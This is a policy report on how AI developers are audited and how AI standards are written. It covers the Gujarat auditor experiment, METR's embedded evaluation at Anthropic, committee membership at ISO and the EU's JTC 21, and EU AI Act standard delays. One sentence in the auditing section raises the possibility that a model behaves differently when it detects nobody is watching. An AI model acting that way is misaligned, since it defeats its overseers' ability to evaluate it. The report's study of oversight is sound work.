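The best direct test of whether payment arrangements affect auditors' reports comes from pollution control in India. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. The board certified the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

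Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, described a two-year experiment that they ran with the board on 473 plants. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the old system and put the other 233 under a new one with several changes:

- Each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
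- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in their smoke. In the researchers' own measurements, 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit, so the auditors evidently knew what reading their clients needed to pass.

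Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. They reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so incompetence can't explain most of the false reports.

The plants also polluted less. Average emissions of air and water pollutants fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' emissions varied). This modest reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

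The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A reformer who copied only the central pool might get a much smaller effect.

Central payment would probably be the easiest part to copy for AI. For example, a team of 20 auditors at each of the six companies would cost roughly $57 million a year, assuming the $472,000 per post that NIST requested for its new AI staff. That is almost six times the Center's current ceiling, but a small expense for companies of this size.

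Assigning auditors at random would be harder because few teams can evaluate a frontier model, and some of their members used to work for the developers. But even a lottery among three or four qualified teams would stop a company from choosing the most agreeable one.

Repeat checks would work well for some parts of an AI audit because a developer can store an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, whereas a smokestack's emissions change from day to day. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But no instrument can measure whether researchers follow their own safety rules or whether a model would behave differently if it detected that nobody was watching, so two honest teams could disagree about both.

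AI also has no equivalent of Gujarat's pollution board, which could punish plants when an honest audit showed that they exceeded legal emissions limits. If an AI auditor sent an equally honest report to a committee of the company's board, the company might do nothing about it. The results on truthful reporting therefore seem more likely to carry over to AI than the results on pollution.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

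Two of the signatories have gone further than the accord requires by having outside evaluators work inside their companies for long periods. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such a team ongoing access and compared its role to that of the government supervisors who work inside banks. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trained its models.

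Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that staff from the nonprofit METR had started this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in mid-November and described agreements with four organizations. The terms differ in important ways.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
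| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

METR's wide access at Anthropic lets it more easily notice problems that nobody thought to include in a contract. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organizations with different specialties, so one may find a flaw that another misses. Anthropic also uses other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but on more restrictive terms than METR's.

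Anthropic believes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR relies on donations and has traditionally refused payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. This removes much of the payment problem that the Gujarat experiment addressed, but Anthropic still chose METR and decides how long it can stay. A developer's competitor can also own part of its evaluator. In 2025, Anthropic took a stake in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors.

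The headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) described the company as unable to silence the evaluators. That is true of their conclusions but less so of their evidence, as METR's next major report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed. The report estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

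Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of narrow redactions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers speed up their own work. Readers therefore have an estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving but lack most of the facts needed to check it.

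METR got the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is a useful practice for other auditors to copy, because without the table readers might have thought the visible evidence was all there was. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Other experts could have helped choose between them if they had seen the material.

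Some redaction is reasonable when the subject is how to build AI faster. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is a good sign for METR's independence, because an evaluator afraid of losing its access might have kept quiet.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a newsletter published a month before METR's staff moved in, argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such close friendships might have to withdraw from an audit.

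The comparison with bank supervisors is certainly too generous. Bank supervisors work for the government, banks can't dismiss them, and their agencies can order banks to change their practices, while METR can only publish its findings. Even government supervisors sometimes become too friendly with the companies they watch, a form of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve an industry instead of the public. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised.

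### Why use private auditors at all

Private organizations can start work quickly. Anthropic had METR's staff working about a month after Amodei made the commitment, while NIST had not announced the winner of its competition for a manufacturing institute after nearly two years. Private evaluators can also offer higher pay than the civil service to the testers the Center struggles to recruit.

Private evaluators may also get to see more than government ones. A developer might let a nonprofit read its internal messages but hesitate to give the same access to a government that could use them in an investigation or an export control order. Private evaluators can also keep working when politics interferes with official testing, as it reportedly did when the administration told the Center to stop publishing some of its findings in June. They aren't completely safe from politics, though, since the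 FTC is investigating METR along with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Without the government's classified knowledge, private auditors would be a poor replacement for the Center. They are better suited to checking a company's everyday practices, which the Center's voluntary agreements hardly cover.

### Ways to make auditors less dependent

The most modest proposal is accreditation, in which an outside body would set minimum qualifications for auditors, review their work and withdraw approval from bad ones. Desai also wants auditors to disclose their business ties with a client before they start, and to state in each report what they didn't examine. These rules would help customers compare reports and would keep out incompetent firms. But accreditation is likely to do little to stop auditors from being lenient with clients they want to keep, unless the accrediting body regularly repeats some of the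 auditors' work. Gujarat's auditors were certified, and Andersen was one of the most respected accounting firms in the world.

Pooled fees would more directly address auditors' financial dependence on the companies they check. Each company would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and the fund would pay the auditors. The board that inspects financial auditors already gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on public companies and brokers. A voluntary pool would be weaker because a company that disliked its auditor's findings could stop contributing.

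The boldest proposal would have a public body assign the auditors. The United States came close to trying this with credit rating agencies, which had given high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis while taking payment from the sellers. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a new board assign agencies to certain investments. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never put it into practice. The Center would be an obvious choice to assign AI auditors, but a president who controlled it could use it to send a hostile auditor to an unpopular company.

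Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a compromise in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), a year or two before Clark helped found Anthropic. The government would set a required level of safety and license private bodies to achieve it. Each developer would have to choose one of these bodies, pay it and follow its rules. The government would check the bodies' results and revoke the licenses of those that were too lenient. Advocates now usually call such a body an independent verification organization. Some want certification to be voluntary, with certified developers getting some protection from lawsuits. Several bills use a version of the idea.

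This would give the government a role again without requiring it to do all the testing. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, and verifiers would still compete for their business. The system would therefore depend on officials who could recognize a lenient verifier, and those officials would need many of the same scarce skills as the Center's testers. Legal protection would also make a mistake more serious, because people harmed by a badly checked model might find it harder to sue.

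Vinh Nguyen expects the six companies to create a self-regulatory body. To make it less dependent on them, Nguyen suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations article that it also admit government laboratories, public-interest groups, and hospitals and financial firms that use frontier models. If the body rejected these members' advice on safety standards, they could object publicly or take the matter to a government overseer. The brokers' body that Nguyen uses as a model is difficult for a few firms to control because it has thousands of members and public-interest directors on its board. An AI version would start with six members, all paying for their own audits.

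## Who sits on the committees that write AI standards

An auditor needs a written standard to check a company against. AI companies can already use one, ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies in Geneva, published in December 2023. ISO sells the 51-page standard for 225 Swiss francs and calls it the world's first for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures that govern an organization's use of AI (ISO 2023). A company following it might make someone responsible for AI risks, assess each system, record what goes wrong and review its policies and procedures every year. The standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy for any system or list the requests that a chatbot must refuse.

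### From proposal to publication

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), 48 of them participate in SC 42, the AI committee that ISO runs with the IEC.

As ISO describes the process, a standard begins with a proposal, and the participating members have three months to vote on it. A simple majority must approve, and at least five members must commit to working on it actively and nominate experts. A working group of these experts then writes successive drafts. They act as individuals and don't represent their countries, though an employer usually pays for their time.

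Once the experts agree, the draft goes to the full committee, whose members send comments and may ask for several more versions. All of ISO's full members then get three months to comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A final two-month yes-or-no ballot uses the same thresholds. If only SC 42's 48 participating members voted and none abstained, 13 votes against would block a standard.

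ISO standards usually take about three years, and ISO/IEC 42001 took slightly longer. Work began on August 26, 2020, and the draft for public comment followed on November 9, 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page on a British website that tracks standards projects. Anyone in Britain who opened a free account could read the draft and comment until January 2, 2023. The final ballot ran from October 6 to December 1, 2023, according to the draft's cover (ISO/IEC 2023), and the standard was published on December 18.

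The British public therefore had less than eight weeks to respond to a document the experts had worked on for more than two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks into the response period, which was late in the process to restructure the document.

Each country decides how to vote through a national "mirror committee". The American committee belongs to the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), and its voting members are organizations. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a membership list from April 2024, names 42 participants. Five are federal agencies, including NIST and the NSA, two are universities, and one is an AI safety nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Most of the others are companies, such as Apple, Intel, Microsoft and Visa. By November 2025, the committee's four officers came from Google, Microsoft, Accenture and CertientAI,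 according to INCITS's *AI*.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that lobbies for technology companies, runs INCITS. The government also pays to take part, and NIST plans to buy a membership from the council for the year beginning in December 2026.

A company gets little power from voting alone. Microsoft, for example, has one of about forty votes in a national committee, which casts one of 48 votes. A company can gain much more power by supplying the people who write the drafts, because few others have the time. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text. The officer spoke anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the European Union, for *Bias baked in* (2025).

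### What one seat costs

Committee members generally pay an annual fee and their own travel costs. INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees* lists the annual fees for a sister committee of the AI committee. A company with revenue above $10 million pays $8,500 a year, while a nonprofit, university or consumer group pays $2,500 and can apply for a waiver.

The table estimates the cost of one seat for about 40 months, the time ISO/IEC 42001 took. It assumes the AI committee charges the same fees, which would mean four annual payments, and the expert makes seven trips at $3,500 each. It also assumes the expert costs the employer $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, and spends one day a week on the standard.

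| | Large company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | $167,000 | $167,000 |
| Travel | $24,500 | $24,500 |
| Membership fees | $34,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $225,500 | $201,500 |

The expert's time makes up about three-quarters of the company's cost and more than four-fifths of the nonprofit's. Waiving all fees would save the nonprofit only 5 percent. If it paid its expert half as much, the seat would still cost about $118,000, which is a lot for an organization with a staff of ten.

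One day a week is also a low estimate. Natalia Giorgi, who follows European AI standards for the European Trade Union Confederation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering feedback while taking an active part in meetings was a full-time job. At the same salary, a full-time seat would cost the nonprofit about $868,000.

A multinational can also gain more seats by joining the national body in each country where it has an office. At these rates, it could maintain an expert in each of seven countries for roughly $1.6 million, a minor expense for a company like Microsoft or Google. In return, its engineers learn early what the standard will require and can argue for practices the company already follows. A charity that improves the same standard gets no such return, because the benefit goes to everyone.

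### How many members work for industry

Europe's AI standards committee, JTC 21, is especially important because companies that follow its finished standards will generally be presumed to comply with the matching parts of EU law. CEN and CENELEC, the two private bodies that run it, don't publish a list of its members, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else attended a meeting.

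Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles or whom others had described as taking part, and added a few names from conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. IBM and Microsoft each had four current employees on the list, and Huawei also had four.

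The count relies on what people write about themselves, and Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm every membership. The European Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so the count misses dozens of people. The group saw no reason to suspect a bias, but consultants have a business reason to advertise this work on LinkedIn and civil servants don't. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 percent, if none of the missing people belonged to either, to 68 percent, if they all did.

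If consultants aren't counted as corporate, the corporate share of the 143 falls to 38 percent. Some consultants may be independent, while others, according to the group's sources, speak for large companies that pay them. Consultants don't have to say publicly whom they speak for.

The main finding, that most participants come from industry, is still fairly safe, because the European Commission (2025) conceded in written answers that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The Commission added that civil society was better represented than in standards work for other safety laws. It also said it was much more involved than usual, with several officials following the discussions.

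Some national committees do publish their member lists, and the campaign group counted those members too. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. The table shows the other counts alongside NIST's AI consortium, a group of outside organizations that helps the agency research how to measure AI.

| Body | Number counted | Business | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
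| JTC 21 (Europe) | 143 people | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| French AI committee | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| British AI committee | 89 members | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| NIST's AI consortium (2024) | 224 organizations | About 58% | About 17% | About 18% |

NIST (2024) lists the consortium's founding members but does not group them by type, so the percentages come from a rough sorting. The business share includes trade associations, and the civil society share includes think tanks and nonprofit research groups such as METR and RAND. Someone else might classify a dozen organizations differently. The list counts each organization once, however many people it sends, and counts Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub separately.

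Business has about the same share in NIST's consortium as in the European committees, but nonprofits are much better represented in the consortium. It is also easier to join, because NIST asks an organization for a letter of interest and then a research agreement, but doesn't require it to join a national standards body first. However, the consortium doesn't vote on standards. According to a NIST notice, it had brought together more than 280 organizations by May 2026, when NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and widened its purpose.

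The most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory found for ISO come from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants together made up half of the participants in ISO's work and nongovernmental organizations made up 3 percent. People who attend both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the group that SC 42 is even more corporate.

### Evidence of influence

We can't tell from membership counts whether companies get their way. The most informative case so far is the attempt to use ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have a quality management system, and JTC 21 had to write a standard for one. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for the ISO text. A Microsoft employee who had edited that text at ISO was also the editor for the quality management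 standard at JTC 21.

ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the act well. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, pointed out that the standard is about an organization and its processes, while the act is about products. More seriously, the Commission objected that the standard deals with risks to the organization, whereas the act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert thought the ISO definition of risk would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits.

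In the end the committee agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what matched European law and change the rest. The argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. *Information technology*, a catalog entry from the German standards body DIN, shows that ISO/IEC 42001 itself became a European standard in 2026, though this doesn't make it a way of complying with the AI Act.

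So the companies had considerable influence at ISO, where nobody had challenged the definition of risk. They had less in Europe, where their opponents could check the draft against a law. Some interviewees suspected that companies had wanted the delay, but offered no proof.

The first draft seems to matter a great deal. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that a committee often starts with an empty page and a request for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the discussion. Anyone who disagrees then has to persuade the others to change the existing text.

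Similar concerns came up when Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. They then asked which kinds of influence mattered most in American AI policy. These came up most often:

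- setting the agenda, for instance by promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for regulation (15 of 17 interviews)
- advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings (13)
- influence over academics, mainly through funding and computing power (10)
- managing information, usually by withholding it (9)
- the status of technology executives and engineers (7)
- influence over the media (7)

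A few interviewees thought industry could capture private standards bodies because it has more money for the work and more seats. Only one, from a European think tank, suggested that companies might be deliberately slowing these bodies down.

These numbers show how many interviews raised each kind of influence, so the most common kind is not necessarily the most effective. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possibilities, which probably made some answers more likely. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that keep out smaller competitors.

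The researchers' definition is also difficult to apply. The experts named 14 goals when asked what AI regulation should achieve. A standard that is easy to meet could look like capture to someone who wants to prevent harm and like good policy to someone who wants more innovation.

Newer research has not settled the matter. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and to avoid or stretch existing laws. The researchers said they were not measuring how far capture occurs. News coverage would be a poor guide to that, especially for standards, because reporters write about lawsuits and political donations much more often than about drafts of standards.

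*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the theory that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can match. It examined 2,664 comments about AI that organizations and individuals had sent to ten federal agencies. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers concluded that public comments alone gave little support to the theory.

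A company can still persuade an agency without citing anything, perhaps with its own engineering data or in a private meeting. An agency may also mention a well-sourced comment without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

To measure influence on a standard properly, a researcher would need every draft, every comment with the commenter's employer, and a record of which changes the committee accepted. Confidentiality rules keep most of this from outsiders. Corporate Europe Observatory has raised the problem with the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry with a letter to the European Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness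 and accountability*, and the Commission has since sent a formal reply.

### Whether industry should have the largest role

The case for giving industry many seats is strongest for frontier models, since hardly anyone outside the companies has trained one. A committee without members who have done so could easily ask for something impossible, such as proof that a model will never give dangerous advice. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States at ISO, invited people to join a new INCITS project on frontier AI risk. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a planned framework for managing the risks specific to these models. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, endorsed the project.

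A voluntary standard also has no effect if companies ignore it, and they are more likely to adopt one that their own engineers helped write. The Commission argues similarly, calling industry's majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Wei and colleagues likewise regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable.

These are good reasons to have developers on the committees, but they don't explain why companies need more than half the seats. Three or four engineers from different developers could probably tell a committee most of what it needs to know about feasibility.

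Many of the questions these committees face go beyond engineering. Suppose a committee is writing a standard for software that screens job applications. Engineers can explain how to measure whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men, but they have no special authority on how large a difference is acceptable. Job applicants have an interest in the answer too. The AI Act leaves such questions open by requiring that the remaining risks of a high-risk system be "acceptable", without giving a number.

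Committees often avoid them by writing about procedures. A standard might require the software company to look for bias, record what it finds and take steps to reduce it. Shrishak pointed out that the company could do all of that and still sell a product that treats women unfairly. Hallensleben acknowledged that standards tend to focus on process and that this makes it harder to enforce a result. The expert who sat on both committees said that requirements cost companies money, and that lobbying by technology companies is one reason ISO's AI standards often contain recommendations instead.

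Industry's preferences are only part of the explanation. ISO has written management standards for decades, on subjects such as quality and information security, and the same text can serve both a hospital and a bank. A numerical limit requires an agreed way to measure the risk, and many AI risks don't have one yet. NIST published its draft on measuring uplift only in November 2026. A sensible compromise might be a standard that specifies which measurements companies should make and publish, and leaves lawmakers to set the limits.

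### Opening the first draft to the public

Since March 2025, NIST has been trying to involve more people before a committee starts work. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025) describes the method, which NIST calls "zero drafts". NIST collects opinions on a topic, writes as complete a draft as it can, and revises the draft after asking for public comments. It then gives the draft to a standards body, which puts it through the normal process.

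Dunietz, who heads NIST's AI standards group, says in the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the agency's staff repeatedly heard two complaints. People wanted some AI standards as soon as possible, and they wanted a much wider range of experts to help write them. These aims usually conflict, because a larger committee takes longer to agree. A zero draft might ease the conflict by letting many people contribute without attending years of meetings.

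NIST (2025) made it easy to comment on its outline of a standard on testing AI systems. It accepted emails, marked-up documents, bullet points and any other format people found convenient, and groups could also hold a listening session to give their views aloud. A tenants' organization worried about software that screens renters could explain the problem in an afternoon, for very little money compared with the $201,500 that a committee seat might cost. Written submissions become public, so a researcher could later compare them with the draft and see whose suggestions NIST took.

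The project addresses the worry about who writes the first draft. It also suits the groups that supplied the most research in the study by Tran and colleagues, because good evidence matters more than stamina in a public request for comments.

But the project took sixteen months to produce its first full draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) announced in July 2026. The draft covers what developers should publish about their models and data. NIST took comments until September 16 and said that the next version might be the last. A standards body must then adopt the text, which could take another year or two. The draft on testing is further behind, and ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists it as the work of one of the consortium's six task groups.

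The committee that receives a zero draft can also change any part of it. If a civil society group persuades NIST to include a strict requirement, company experts can take it out a year later, at meetings the group can't afford to attend. NIST could make this harder by publishing a comparison of its draft with the final standard and asking the committee to explain the main differences.

### Paying for civil society seats

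A 2012 EU regulation gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to be represented in standards work. The EU already helps to fund one organization to represent each group, including a trade union confederation for workers.

Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups, where arguments count. But the funded organizations can't vote on the finished drafts, because only national delegations can. They also have no automatic right to attend ISO's meetings, where much of the text may originate. One nonprofit expert waited nine months for access to the committee's documents.

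The American system would be easier to change in this respect, because a nonprofit that joins an INCITS committee can become a voting member. On the assumptions used earlier, ten nonprofit seats on a new standard would cost about $2 million over 40 months, or $600,000 a year, which is 6 percent of the Center's $10 million ceiling. Ten full-time experts would cost about $2.6 million a year, and NIST would struggle to fund that from its present budget.

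Someone would also have to choose the ten groups, and an administration or a foundation could favor its allies. A fund that supported any qualified group up to a fixed amount, with a lottery if too many applied, would make favoritism harder. It would have to promise the money for at least three or four years, because an expert who left after one year would miss the votes.

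## How the European Union turns its AI law into technical standards

The standards from JTC 21, Europe's AI standards committee, matter more than ISO's because EU lawmakers left the technical detail of the AI Act to the committee. The Act, which became law in August 2024, sets broad duties for companies that sell high-risk AI systems. Harmonised standards supply the detail, and private bodies write them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU has regulated product safety this way since 1985. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the Commission has relied on a code of practice instead.

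### From a broad duty to a published standard

Article 9 of the act, on risk management, is an example of the legal text the committee has to work with. The company responsible for a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It must keep doing this for as long as the system is in use. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might test whether it marks down older people. But the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, didn't specify which test to use or how large a difference between older and younger applicants would be too much.

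The Commission next issues a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that run JTC 21. The *General FAQ* lists ten areas in the Commission's request on AI, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A committee of national officials, but not Parliament, votes on such a request before the Commission adopts it, so governments have some say in what the standards must cover.

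One of JTC 21's working groups then drafts the risk management standard. Small Business Standards, one of the four organizations the EU funds to represent outside interests, leads this group. Together the four receive about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, judging by the averages the European Commission gave the European Ombudsman in February 2026. The Commission also gives CEN and CENELEC grants to draft AI standards, and they can use this money to hire outside experts.

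Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work. They can explain the law and warn about problems, but they don't write the text or vote on it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Under their checklist, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, someone else should be able to repeat the tests, and the requirements should apply to products and not to the company's competence or resources. The last criterion is awkward for risk management, which is mostly something a company does.

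After a public comment period, the national standards bodies decide whether to adopt the draft. The Commission then checks the adopted standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From that day, authorities must presume that a system following the standard meets the legal duties the standard covers. An annex to each standard shows which clauses cover which duties.

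This presumption shifts the burden of proof to the regulator. A regulator that suspected the hiring software was unsafe would have to show that it broke the law despite following the standard. A competitor that had used its own method would have to prove that the method was good enough. The standard is voluntary, but most companies will probably prefer to leave the burden of proof with the regulator.

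Parliament and the member states have most influence at the beginning of the process.

| Step | Who decides | How Parliament and member states can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Parliament and the Council | They write it and can amend it |
| Standardisation request | Commission | Member states vote in a committee |
| Drafting and adoption | JTC 21 and the national standards bodies | Governments can send experts and comments |
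| Assessment and publication | Commission | Parliament or any member state can lodge a formal objection |
| Common specifications, if standards fail | Commission | Member states vote in a committee |

A formal objection isn't a veto. After receiving one, the Commission decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards. CEN and CENELEC missed it. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final act and extended the deadline to August, which the two bodies also missed.

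Starting early was reasonable because a standard often takes three years, but the experts had to write detailed rules for a law that was still changing. The argument over reusing ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. In its February 2025 review, only two months before the standards were due, the Commission found further gaps.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They let AI standards skip the usual final vote if the drafts had passed the public comment stage, and assigned small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. This saved time but gave other members fewer chances to object to late changes.

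The act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, fail to follow the request or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of compliance as those that follow the standards. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, the Commission should first consider whether technical complexity caused any delay (Springlex, 2024).

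CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, so the Commission had a fairly strong case for using this power. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps. To write the specifications itself, the Commission would have had to find its own experts and settle the same technical arguments, probably with less support from industry. But the power puts little pressure on JTC 21 to work faster when the Commission is so reluctant to use it.

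### The digital omnibus

The EU decided to postpone the duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the digital omnibus on AI. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) explained that the proposal would start the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and other support were available. The proposal also set final dates by which the rules would start even without them.

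This would have spared companies from meeting duties that nobody had explained in detail. It would also have let a private committee influence when a public law took effect, and a company that wanted more time could have got it by prolonging an argument in JTC 21.

Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, and the Council approved it on June 29. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* entered into force on July 27, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems would otherwise have started.

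| Event | Original plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC deliver the standards | April 2025 | First one adopted in July 2026 |
| Duties start for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| Duties start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

The regulation cites late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the postponement. Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply in August 2026, when the Official Journal did not yet list any standards for the act.

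The delay also exempts more systems, because the duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before the start date also exempts later units of the same model. A company could launch its hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting Article 9. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

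*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argued that the omnibus's changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the omnibus did change little about those demands. But it also moved AI in machinery mostly under separate safety legislation and gave the Commission considerable new enforcement powers, and these changes are more than cosmetic.

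The first standard, EN 18286, was ready just before the omnibus took effect. It covers the quality management system that a provider must have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on July 30. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to July 12 and its listing in the Official Journal to October 14, almost 41 months after the first request.

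The other standards were still in development in October, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. A company can therefore get the presumption for its quality management system, but not yet for the risk management that the system is supposed to include. If the risk management standard came out in mid-2027 and the Commission took three months to approve it, as it did with EN 18286, companies would have only a few months to adjust before the new deadline.

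### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk duties were originally due. Every developer must document its models and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

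JTC 21 could not have written standards for these duties in time. The act provided for a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organized the work and appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They wrote three public drafts and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, ten weeks late but less than ten months after the process began.

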